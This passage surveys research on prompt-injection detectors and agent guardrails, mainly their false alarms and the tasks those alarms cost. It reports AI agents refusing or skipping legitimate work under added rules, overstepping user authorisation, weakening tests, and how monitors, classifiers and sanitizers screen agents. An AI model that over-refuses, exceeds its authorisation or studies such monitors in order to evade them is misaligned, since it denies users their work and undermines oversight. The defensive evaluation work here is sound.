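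### Harmless requests in context

A single sentence tells a guard little about what the user is doing, so *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) puts trigger words into requests that suit a particular assistant, for shopping, travel, films, stocks, Covid questions or Python code. Each attack starts with a normal request, moves to a new topic and ends with a malicious instruction. The harmless version follows the same structure, with a trigger word from NotInject in the middle, but ends with another reasonable request, such as a preference for eco-friendly flights.

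ProtectAI v2 flagged from 27% (Python) to 82% (travel) of these harmless requests. GPT-4o flagged 3% to 13%, but it had an advantage because it had also generated the data. The results for two other detectors look unreliable. InjecGuard was wrong on at least 98% of both the attacks and the harmless requests in five of the six domains. To be wrong this often, it must have separated the two classes almost perfectly, so someone may have swapped its output labels. A swap would also explain why Fmops flagged nothing here but nearly everything in Li and Liu's tests.

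Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors called CaptureGuard for three of the domains. On test requests from the same generator, the detectors flagged at most 2.1% of harmless requests and missed almost no attacks. But CaptureGuard flagged 21% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. InjecGuard had flagged 24.8% after training on public datasets alone, before its remedy, so the new examples seem to have done little for harmless text from elsewhere. These results cover only what users type, because CAPTURE has no indirect injections.

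### PIDS-Bench: nearly perfect on one test, a third wrong on another

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested more directly whether a cure for over-defence also works on other text. Their benchmark consists of English prompts, not tool outputs. The main collection has 35,000 prompts, of which 27,093 are for training. They kept all paraphrases of a prompt together in either the training or the test data, and built five further sets to test for particular weaknesses.

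| Test set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 3,918 | Attacks and harmless prompts from the same sources as the training data |
| Attack types | 2,297 | Mostly the same prompts, rebalanced across six types of attack |
| Hard harmless | 1,472 | Harmless prompts about security, system prompts or model behaviour |
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Attacks with altered characters |
| New domains | 2,000 | Medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks |
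| New layouts | 1,998 | Prompts in JSON, inside padding or after an official-looking prefix |

Shire and Kim took 872 of the prompts in the hard harmless set from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. They chose these by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark to resemble attacks as closely as possible while remaining harmless.

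The researchers trained three of the seven detectors themselves: a word-frequency classifier and two fine-tuned encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each encoder five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The other four were public models at their default settings. All figures except F1 are false-positive rates.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Hard harmless, public | Hard harmless, written | New layouts |
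|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but it flagged almost a third of the public security-related prompts. Mislabelled prompts cannot explain much of this difference. One of the researchers checked 200 hard harmless prompts and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who had not seen the labels, agreed on all but one of the 200.

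Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the over-defence, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard flagged fewer hard harmless prompts overall than the detectors they had trained. But these two guards also caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, and ProtectAI v2, an injection detector, had the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts.

The layout tests most closely resemble an agent's tool outputs. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 72% of harmless prompts wrapped in JSON. The prompts came from the hard harmless set, where its overall false-positive rate was 38%, so the wrapping apparently nearly doubled the rate.

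On new domains, two of the detectors had very different problems:

| Domain | DistilBERT FPR | DistilBERT recall | Word-frequency FPR | Word-frequency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT missed most attacks in the code domain but raised few false alarms there, while in law it caught most attacks but raised many false alarms. A single score for new domains would hide both problems. The false-alarm rate in law also varied widely across the model's five training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

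On disguised attacks, recall was 98.7% for DeBERTa, 98.8% for DistilBERT, 90.6% for ProtectAI v2 and 32.4% for Prompt Guard 2. DeBERTa and DistilBERT were trained on the same kinds of disguise, so their recall here does not show how well they would handle unfamiliar disguises.

### What the false alarms have in common

Guards flag some harmless content because of its vocabulary. A set of hand-written keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. In the word-frequency classifier, the words that counted most towards an attack included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". One harmless request for help with writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Several of these words are also common in ordinary technical records, which an agent may read often.

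Phrasing also affects how often a guard flags a prompt. Shire and Kim marked public prompts that assign a role, set up a fictional scenario or give an order to run a command. DeBERTa flagged 59% of these and 25% of the rest. It also flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS (a collection of real chatbot conversations), 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. The difference between sources remained after the researchers controlled for phrasing.

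The harmless training data included paraphrases of other prompts from two of the three collections, but nothing from LMSYS. This fits Fomin's result on the Enron emails, where a probe raised far fewer false alarms after training on other emails from the same source. The comparison between collections is only suggestive, because they differ in many ways and Shire and Kim did not retrain the detectors with one source left out.

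### Extra harmless examples help only with similar text

Shire and Kim then tried a remedy like Li and Liu's. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained both encoders. The new prompts resembled the 600 written ones in the test, but no prompt appeared in both sets.

| False-positive rate | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
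|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Both together | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The remedy almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but had no measurable effect for DeBERTa on the public ones. DistilBERT improved by seven points on the public prompts, but the change varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. The last row shows the problem reduced by half, which doesn't represent the result on either kind of prompt.

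Adding more examples does not seem to help. The false-alarm rate on public prompts showed no downward trend with 100, 200, 300 or 419 added examples. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from the public collections. That might work better, but it would not show how the detector handles harmless prompts from a collection it has not seen.

### What moving the threshold can do

Raising the threshold is the simplest response to false alarms because it requires no new data or training, though it also lets more attacks through. It works well when harmless text scores just above the threshold and attacks score much higher, but it cannot separate the two when both have the same high scores.

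DeBERTa's scores on the hard harmless prompts show why raising the threshold can fail. In one training run, 62.8% of the prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, leaving about 5% in between. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could therefore lower the false-positive rate by at most about 5 points. Shire and Kim also rescaled the scores, which halved the calibration error. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 38.3%, because this kind of rescaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5.

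### Why a 1% false-positive rate can be too high

The rarer attacks are, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. If *π* is the share of outputs that contain an injection, *r* the recall and *f* the FPR, then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose one in 1,000 outputs contains an injection, and a guard has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 outputs, the guard catches 80 of the 100 injections and flags 999 harmless outputs, so only about 7% of its alarms are real.

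Better recall would hardly help, because even if the guard caught every injection, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at 80% recall, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.08%. Shire and Kim calculated DeBERTa's precision the same way at its tuned threshold and got 89% when a tenth of the prompts were attacks, but 7% when one in 1,000 was.

Jacob and colleagues argue for testing detectors at very low false-positive rates. They compare a business that screens only its own application's requests, which are one kind of traffic, with a company that provides a language model to others. The model provider would also have to screen an enormous number of ordinary chats, in which users have little reason to attack themselves, so almost every alarm would be false.

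The PromptShield detectors were trained on 20,000 examples, about half of which contained injections, and tested on different datasets with different attack wording. The table gives recall at four false-positive rates. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for the largest detector, assuming one injection in 1,000.

| FPR | Prompt Guard 1 | InjecGuard | PromptShield (DeBERTa) | PromptShield (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Real alarms, Llama version |
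|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 43.2% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 16.3% | 40.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 31.5% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0% | 47.5% | 49% |

At a 1% false positive rate, more than nine in ten of the Llama version's alarms would be false, even though its performance looks excellent at that setting. Tightening the threshold to a 0.1% false positive rate reduces its recall by almost a third but makes each alarm more than four times as likely to be correct. An operator could reasonably choose either setting, depending on what an alarm triggers.

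The zero for the DeBERTa version means that no usable threshold gave a 0.05% FPR. ProtectAI v2 also had no usable threshold at that rate, and ProtectAI v1 had none at either 0.05% or 0.1%. Even when a usable threshold exists, it can be extreme. At a threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 1 caught 22.8% of attacks with a 2.9% FPR, and the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the FPR down to about 1%.

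Model size and training data both affected detection. A Llama detector with 1 billion parameters caught 30.8% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, less than half as many as the larger one. The larger one caught only 28.1% when trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000. At the strictest threshold, including chat data in training cut the false-positive rate on chats from 0.32% to 0.06%, but it also cut recall on application data from 70.9% to 53.7%. A business that screens only its own application might therefore do better to leave chat data out of training.

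Results at such low rates are also less certain. Jacob and colleagues tested on about 24,000 samples, so an FPR of 0.05% means that at most a dozen harmless samples were flagged. They also found that performance at the lowest rates changed depending on which examples they set aside for validation.

### No threshold met both targets

Shire and Kim tested whether moving the threshold could fix the false alarms. For each of their three trained detectors, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and an FPR of at most 10% on the public security-related prompts. No threshold met both targets for any detector in any training run. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-frequency classifier. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12.3%, with DistilBERT.

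This result depends on the F1 target, which requires a recall of at least 90%. An operator willing to miss more attacks could flag fewer harmless prompts. With a threshold chosen using the hard harmless prompts themselves, DistilBERT could flag as few as 5% of them while catching 79% of attacks. This is a best case, because a real operator would have to choose the threshold without labels for those prompts.

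Shire and Kim chose thresholds in the usual way, by maximising F1 on validation data. For DeBERTa, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. F1 was almost the same at all of these values, so it gave no basis for choosing between them. An operator who retrains a detector should therefore not reuse the old threshold.

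Recall at a 1% false positive rate, the field's standard measure, would not have revealed the problem either. DeBERTa caught 98.4% of attacks at that rate on the ordinary test. The measure depends on which harmless texts are used to set the threshold, and in this test they resembled the training data.

### Do these tests exaggerate the problem?

A fair objection is that real email doesn't consist of sentences written around the word "ignore". Shire and Kim warn against reading their rates as forecasts for real use. The objection also has some support from Prompt Guard 2, which flagged 10.2% of their public security-related prompts but only 0.6% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo.

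Ordinary text can also cause many false alarms. Two detectors flagged about a quarter of the legal documents in PIDS-Bench, which were European Court of Human Rights judgments that had not been chosen to resemble attacks. PIGuard did well on NotInject but flagged a much larger share of AgentDojo's routine outputs. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. DeBERTa's 1.2% false-alarm rate on the ordinary test probably underestimates its rate on other text, since the harmless prompts in that test came from the same sources as its training data.

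How much the security-related prompts matter depends on how common they are. If they make up a share *q* of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is

*f* = *q* · *f*ₛ + (1 − *q*) · *f*ₒ

where *f*ₛ is the rate on security-related text and *f*ₒ the rate on ordinary text. With DeBERTa's rates of 31.4% and 1.2%, the overall rate is 1.5% if one harmless text in a hundred concerns security, and 4.3% if one in ten does. For most office assistants the difference from 1.2% would be small, while an assistant for a security team might see a false alarm on every third text.

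Even rare security text becomes a problem at the very low FPRs that Jacob and colleagues recommend. If it makes up 1% of harmless traffic and the operator wants an overall FPR of 0.1%, the guard can flag at most 10% of the security text, even if it flags no other harmless traffic. None of Shire and Kim's three detectors could reach that 10% rate with an F1 of 0.95.

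## How do false alarms turn into lost tasks?

A guard that screens every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during a task. If the software stops the agent at any alarm, one false alarm among dozens of correct verdicts is enough to lose the task. A false-positive rate (FPR) that is low for a single output can therefore be high for a whole task.

### From one output to a whole task

Suppose a guard flags each harmless output with probability *f*, and its errors are independent. One output passes with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* outputs in a task pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is

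*b* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

This is the expected share of blocked tasks. When *f* is small, *b* is slightly less than *n* times *f*.

Liu's replay of AgentDojo and τ-bench gives both an FPR and a measured share of blocked tasks, so its results can be used to test the formula. AgentDojo's 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 per task, and τ-bench averaged about 2.3.

| Detector | Benchmark | FPR | Blocked tasks, formula | Blocked tasks, measured |
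|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | AgentDojo | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Sheltron | AgentDojo | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | τ-bench | 46.2% | 75.5% | 67.7% |

The formula is nearly right for ProtectAI v1 but predicts too many lost tasks for most of the others. One reason is that false alarms cluster. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs in 67 different tasks, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 outputs in only 52. Both detectors screened the same tasks, so the difference must come from where the alarms fell. A detector that flags one bank record will probably flag the next one too, but a second alarm cannot block the same task again.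 ProtectAI v1's 12 alarms fell in 12 different tasks, the most they could block, which explains why it did slightly worse than the formula predicts.

The other reason is that tasks differ in length, which matters mainly for guards whose FPR already makes them unusable. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but a guard with PIGuard's FPR of 29.5% would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 87.7% of the long ones, or 58.6% overall instead of 70.5%. At an FPR of 3.5%, the same mixture would lower the blocked share only from 11.7% to 11.4%.

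### Longer tasks and longer texts

AgentDojo's tasks are short. The next table applies the formula to longer ones.

| FPR | 10 outputs | 50 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | nearly 100% |

At an FPR of 1%, a guard would block about 39% of tasks with 50 outputs. An operator who can accept a blocked share *b* can solve the formula for the FPR:

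*f* = 1 − (1 − *b*)^(1/*n*)

To lose no more than 5% of 50-output tasks to false alarms, a guard can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless outputs. At that false alarm rate, even the largest PromptShield detector missed about a third of attacks.

The false-alarm rate per step helps explain why agents lost almost no tasks with WARD but many with WebAgentGuard. WARD's rate on WebArena was 0.35% or less, while WebAgentGuard's was 12% to 14%.

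The windows of a long text compound in the same way. With *m* windows per output and an error rate of *f*_w per window, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the task is

*b* = 1 − (1 − *f*_w)^(*mn*)

Ten outputs of six windows each require 60 verdicts, so an error rate of 1% per window would block 45% of such tasks. The longest pages in BrowseSafe have about 80,000 tokens and would need 157 windows of 512 tokens. Even at an error rate of 0.1% per window, one such page would raise a false alarm about 15% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors. An operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the highest window score in each whole output. The FPR then includes the effect of splitting outputs into windows, as the rates in Liu's comparison do.

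### From blocked tasks to unfinished ones

Blocking a task costs the user nothing if the agent would have failed anyway. Suppose an unguarded agent completes a share *u* of harmless tasks, every alarm ends the task, and the guard is equally likely to block easy and hard tasks. The guarded agent will then complete

*u*(1 − *b*)

A study of household robots in a simulator is a good test of this formula. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 safe tasks to an agent planned by GPT-4o, with one guard attached at a time. The guards defend against jailbreaks, so their error rates are not evidence about injection detectors, but the arithmetic of lost tasks is the same. The researchers count a false positive once per instruction, so their FPR is already the blocked share *b*.

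| Guard | Safe tasks blocked | Completed, formula | Completed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text and image | 11.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.4% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 21.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

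(The Llama Guard and EMBGuard rows are for guards that check the agent's plan before it acts.)

For every guard except RoboSafe, the formula comes within about two points of the measured result. With RoboSafe, the agent completed about twice as many tasks as predicted, possibly because RoboSafe can propose corrective actions instead of ending the task. RoboSafe was also the best defence in the study. Under attack, the agent caused the intended harm in 5.8% of cases, compared with 47.7% with no guard. However, the robot also refused nine in ten safe requests, which left it of little use.

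The 2024 AgentDojo paper includes an early measurement for injection detectors. Debenedetti and colleagues screened every tool output with ProtectAI v2 and aborted the agent after any alarm. GPT-4o's utility on harmless tasks fell from 69.0% to 41.5%, and they concluded that the detector had too many false positives.

That loss is large, but smaller than Liu's replay would predict. With 69.1% of tasks blocked, the agent should have completed only about 21%. The two experiments used different versions of the benchmark, and a working agent chooses its own tool calls instead of following the reference sequence. The 2024 percentages also exactly match 434 and 261 out of 629, the number of security cases. This suggests that the researchers counted each task once for every attacker goal paired with it, which gives banking tasks extra weight. A replay therefore takes little computation and is useful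 for comparing detectors, but it only roughly predicts utility.

Aborting also loses the user's task when the alarm is correct. With attacks present, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%, but utility fell from 50.0% to 21.1%. If an invitation in the user's calendar contains an injection, stopping the agent protects the security code but leaves the user without a list of the day's appointments.

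### A re-test, and problems with the benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a far greater loss from this kind of detector on τ-bench. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 51.7% of tasks unguarded and 6.9% with the detector. If the detector was ProtectAI v2, as in AgentDojo, the formula predicts a similar figure of about 10%, because Liu found that ProtectAI v2 blocked 80.3% of τ-bench tasks. The detector stopped every attack, but that is expected of a defence that prevents nearly all work.

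The same paper compares the AgentDojo detector's 41.5% utility with 83.0% for an undefended agent. A fairer baseline is the undefended agent's 69.0% from the results published in 2024, because the detector's row matches those results. Using 83.0% makes the detector appear to halve utility.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found several faults in the benchmarks themselves:

- **Deleted information.** Some AgentDojo injections overwrite text the user's task depends on, such as the items and amounts in a bill. The agent cannot then finish the task even if it ignores the attack.
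- **Rigid scoring.** One AgentDojo task asks for an article summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The scoring code requires the colleague's inbox to grow by exactly one message, so a correct summary fails if the agent also sends anything else.
- **Forced attacks.** Agent Security Bench (ASB), another simulated test, adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
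- **Missing or weak measures of utility.** InjecAgent has none. In ASB, an agent can get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

Correcting the AgentDojo faults raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Part of the utility loss that earlier papers attributed to attacks or defences therefore came from the benchmark. Utility without attacks is a better measure of the tasks lost to false alarms, because overwritten data doesn't affect it.

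### Removing the text instead of stopping the task

The compounding formula assumes that every false alarm ends the task. If a false alarm costs the task only with probability *d*, the expected share of lost tasks is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

When the software aborts the task after a false alarm, *d* is 1. With an FPR of 1% and 50 outputs per task, about 39% of tasks are lost. If the software can save nine out of ten tasks after a false alarm, *d* is 0.1 and the loss falls to about 5%. A tenfold cut in the FPR would reduce the loss by the same amount, but raising the threshold to achieve it would miss more attacks. However, continuing a task after an alarm may also give a real attack another chance to succeed.

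Removing only the suspicious text is one such response. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a guard called the Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task, the arguments of the tool call and the tool's output. It rewrites the output to leave out any suspected injection, and the agent reads the new version. On τ-bench, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 59.1% of harmless tasks, more than the 51.7% it completed without a guard.

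On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer also stopped every attack, but utility without attacks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. Both figures have a margin of error of more than five points, so chance may explain part of the difference. Nine tasks failed more often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. The researchers attributed seven of these to mistakes by the agent and two to the Sanitizer removing information the agent needed. They still report no false positives for the Sanitizer, so a guard that edits text can evidently make a task fail without its developers counting a false alarm.

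The same paper includes a guard that strips unnecessary private data from the agent's outgoing tool calls, but it can also strip data the task requires. Used together with the Sanitizer, it reduced utility on harmless AgentDojo tasks to 58.4% without further improving security against the benchmark's own attacks.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a lighter edit. It prompts a general language model to check a tool output for an injection and copy out any it finds. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them. It then deletes the matching passage and gives the agent the rest.

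They tested the method on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and measured utility with attacks present. FNR is the false-negative rate.

| Guard | FPR | FNR | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.08% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
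| ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector | 28.41% | 22.03% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

With the stronger models, utility was higher than with no guard, because the agent could continue the user's task once the software had deleted the injection. A low false positive rate does not guarantee this gain. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, raised almost no false alarms, but utility still fell by 18 points, probably because the software blocked the injected outputs it caught instead of cleaning them, so correct alarms led to lost tasks.

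Results for GPT-3.5 show more directly how false alarms reduce utility. When its instructions did not define prompt injection, the model flagged 0.06% of clean outputs and missed 60% of injected ones, and utility was 70.1%. When Shi and colleagues added a definition, it missed only 16% of injected outputs but flagged 11.2% of clean ones, and utility fell to 51.4%. The software responded to alarms in the same way in both tests, so removing text does not make a high false-alarm rate harmless.

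The paper does not report utility without attacks, so the loss of utility for ordinary users is uncertain. The compounding formula suggests that GPT-4.1, with an FPR of 0.56% and 3.5 outputs per task, would wrongly edit something in about 2% of AgentDojo tasks. The paper's security results also depend on the attacks used. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried progressively stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 75.5% eventually succeeded against PromptArmor and 30% against the Sanitizer.

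### Telling the agent what is wrong

Mou and colleagues built their guard, TS-Guard, to give the agent feedback instead of stopping it. It is based on Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. For each proposed tool call, TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then gives three labels: whether the user's request is harmful (*h*), whether the call is linked to an attack in the history (*v*), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe (*y*).

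The training data consists of 2,193 labelled steps from two collections of agent runs. The researchers used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind WebAgentGuard and StepGuard, with the reward

*R* = 1 − ⅓[*h* wrong] − ⅓[*v* wrong] − ⅓[*y* wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose TS-Guard correctly labels a user's request as harmless and a call as unrelated to any attack, but wrongly labels the call unsafe. That false alarm still earns two-thirds of the full reward, whereas StepGuard's scheme gives no reward for a wrong verdict. Even so, training on all three labels gave a higher F1 and fewer false alarms than training on the safety label alone. Reinforcement learning alone also worked better for TS-Guard than imitation followed by reinforcement learning, although it failed completely for the larger version of WebAgentGuard.

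Training greatly reduced over-defence, the flagging of safe steps. On 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, the published accuracy and recall imply that the untrained Qwen model flagged 78% of safe steps and that the trained model, TS-Guard, flagged 7%. Recall, the share of unsafe steps caught, fell from 99% to 89%. GPT-4o, without special training, caught every unsafe step but flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues observe that an injection anywhere in the history was enough to make several models reject a harmless call.

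They then compared two responses to TS-Guard's alarms. In one, Meta's LlamaFirewall stopped the agent. In the other, called TS-Flow, the software passed TS-Guard's full output to the agent before the call ran. The results are for agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, run on AgentDojo with attacks present.

| Guard and response | GPT-4o utility | GPT-4o attack success | Qwen utility | Qwen attack success |
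|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 56.2% | 42.6% | 17.6% |
| TS-Guard, stop | 20.8% | 0.95% | 36.5% | 1.05% |
| TS-Guard, feedback | 42.8% | 1.16% | 42.7% | 1.79% |
| ShieldAgent, feedback | 24.9% | 1.35% | 26.4% | 0.93% |
| Safiron, feedback | 22.4% | 7.68% | 25.8% | 6.85% |

When the guard gave feedback instead of stopping the agent, the GPT-4o agent completed about twice as many tasks, and the attack success rate rose by only 0.2 points. The Qwen agent regained the six points it had lost when the guard stopped it. GPT-4o gained more because, without a guard, it followed more than half of the attacks, so there were more errors for feedback to correct.

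The comparison has two weaknesses. LlamaFirewall also ran Prompt Guard 2 on the agent's inputs, so the two set-ups differed in more than how they responded to TS-Guard's alarms. And all the tasks contained attacks, so the difference in utility includes tasks saved after correct alarms as well as false ones.

Feedback also did not make up for ShieldAgent's many false alarms. ShieldAgent flagged about 54% of safe AgentDojo steps, by the same calculation as before, and even with feedback, both agents completed fewer tasks than with no guard. An agent can try another approach after one false alarm, but that doesn't help if the guard rejects the next call too.

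The content of the feedback also matters. On ASB, Mou and colleagues gave the Qwen agent either TS-Guard's full output or only its safety rating. With the full output, the agent completed 58.1% of tasks and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. With only the rating, it completed 52.5% of tasks and 26.0% of attacks succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to use the feedback, and that they trained the guard separately from the agents it advises.

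StepGuard reports similar results on harmless tasks for a guard that gives feedback. Utility did not fall on AgentDojo, but it fell by 6.6 points on the harder AgentDyn.

### When a coding agent gives up too early

An agent can respond to a warning by abandoning more work than it needs to. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) studied this in Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The guardrail is a set of 15 rules, not a separate model. The rules were drawn from 461 recorded failures, and the agent loads them as instructions when they are relevant. One rule forbids weakening a failing test unless the user has asked for the test to be changed.

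The researchers ran each of 100 coding tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task contained legitimate work and one troublesome step, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
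| Agent refused or skipped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had changed each of the 300 guarded runs. The agent lost useful work in 55 of them. In 29 of those 55, the rules also prevented an abnormal action. In 25, the only effect was lost work, and in the remaining one the agent also behaved less safely. Another 100 runs became safer without any loss of work.

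Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. The evidence that unnecessary refusals increased is much stronger. The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements. Every task also contained a trap, so the study does not show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary coding.

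### False alarms in real use

Few developers publish false-alarm rates from agents doing real work. Anthropic did in March 2026, when it reported results for Claude Code's action classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

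| Test | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also let some dangerous actions through. Most calls never reach this stage, so the extra reasoning adds little overhead. The real dangerous actions in the test came from Claude going beyond what the user authorised, not from instructions planted by an attacker. The post gives no false positive rate for the separate probe that screens tool outputs for injections.

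Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would be too high if every false alarm ended the session. By the compounding formula, false alarms would end 18% of sessions with 50 checked calls and 55% of those with 200. Anthropic gives the same reason for letting Claude try again after a block.

The system turns to a person after 20 blocks in total or three in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls on average for false alarms alone to cause 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but an agent's second attempt often resembles its first, so the classifier may well repeat its mistake.

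Some systems bring in a person sooner. OpenAI gave o3 Operator, its browser agent, a monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious activity. Operator also asks the user to confirm before it completes a transaction. A pause preserves the task if the user is there to respond, but an agent working overnight may wait for hours.

People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Claude Code's users approve 93% of its ordinary permission prompts, and Anthropic warns that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. A guard with few false alarms would ask much less often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sending every alarm to the user would produce, on average, fewer than one mistaken request per 200 checked calls, so users would have more reason to read each request.
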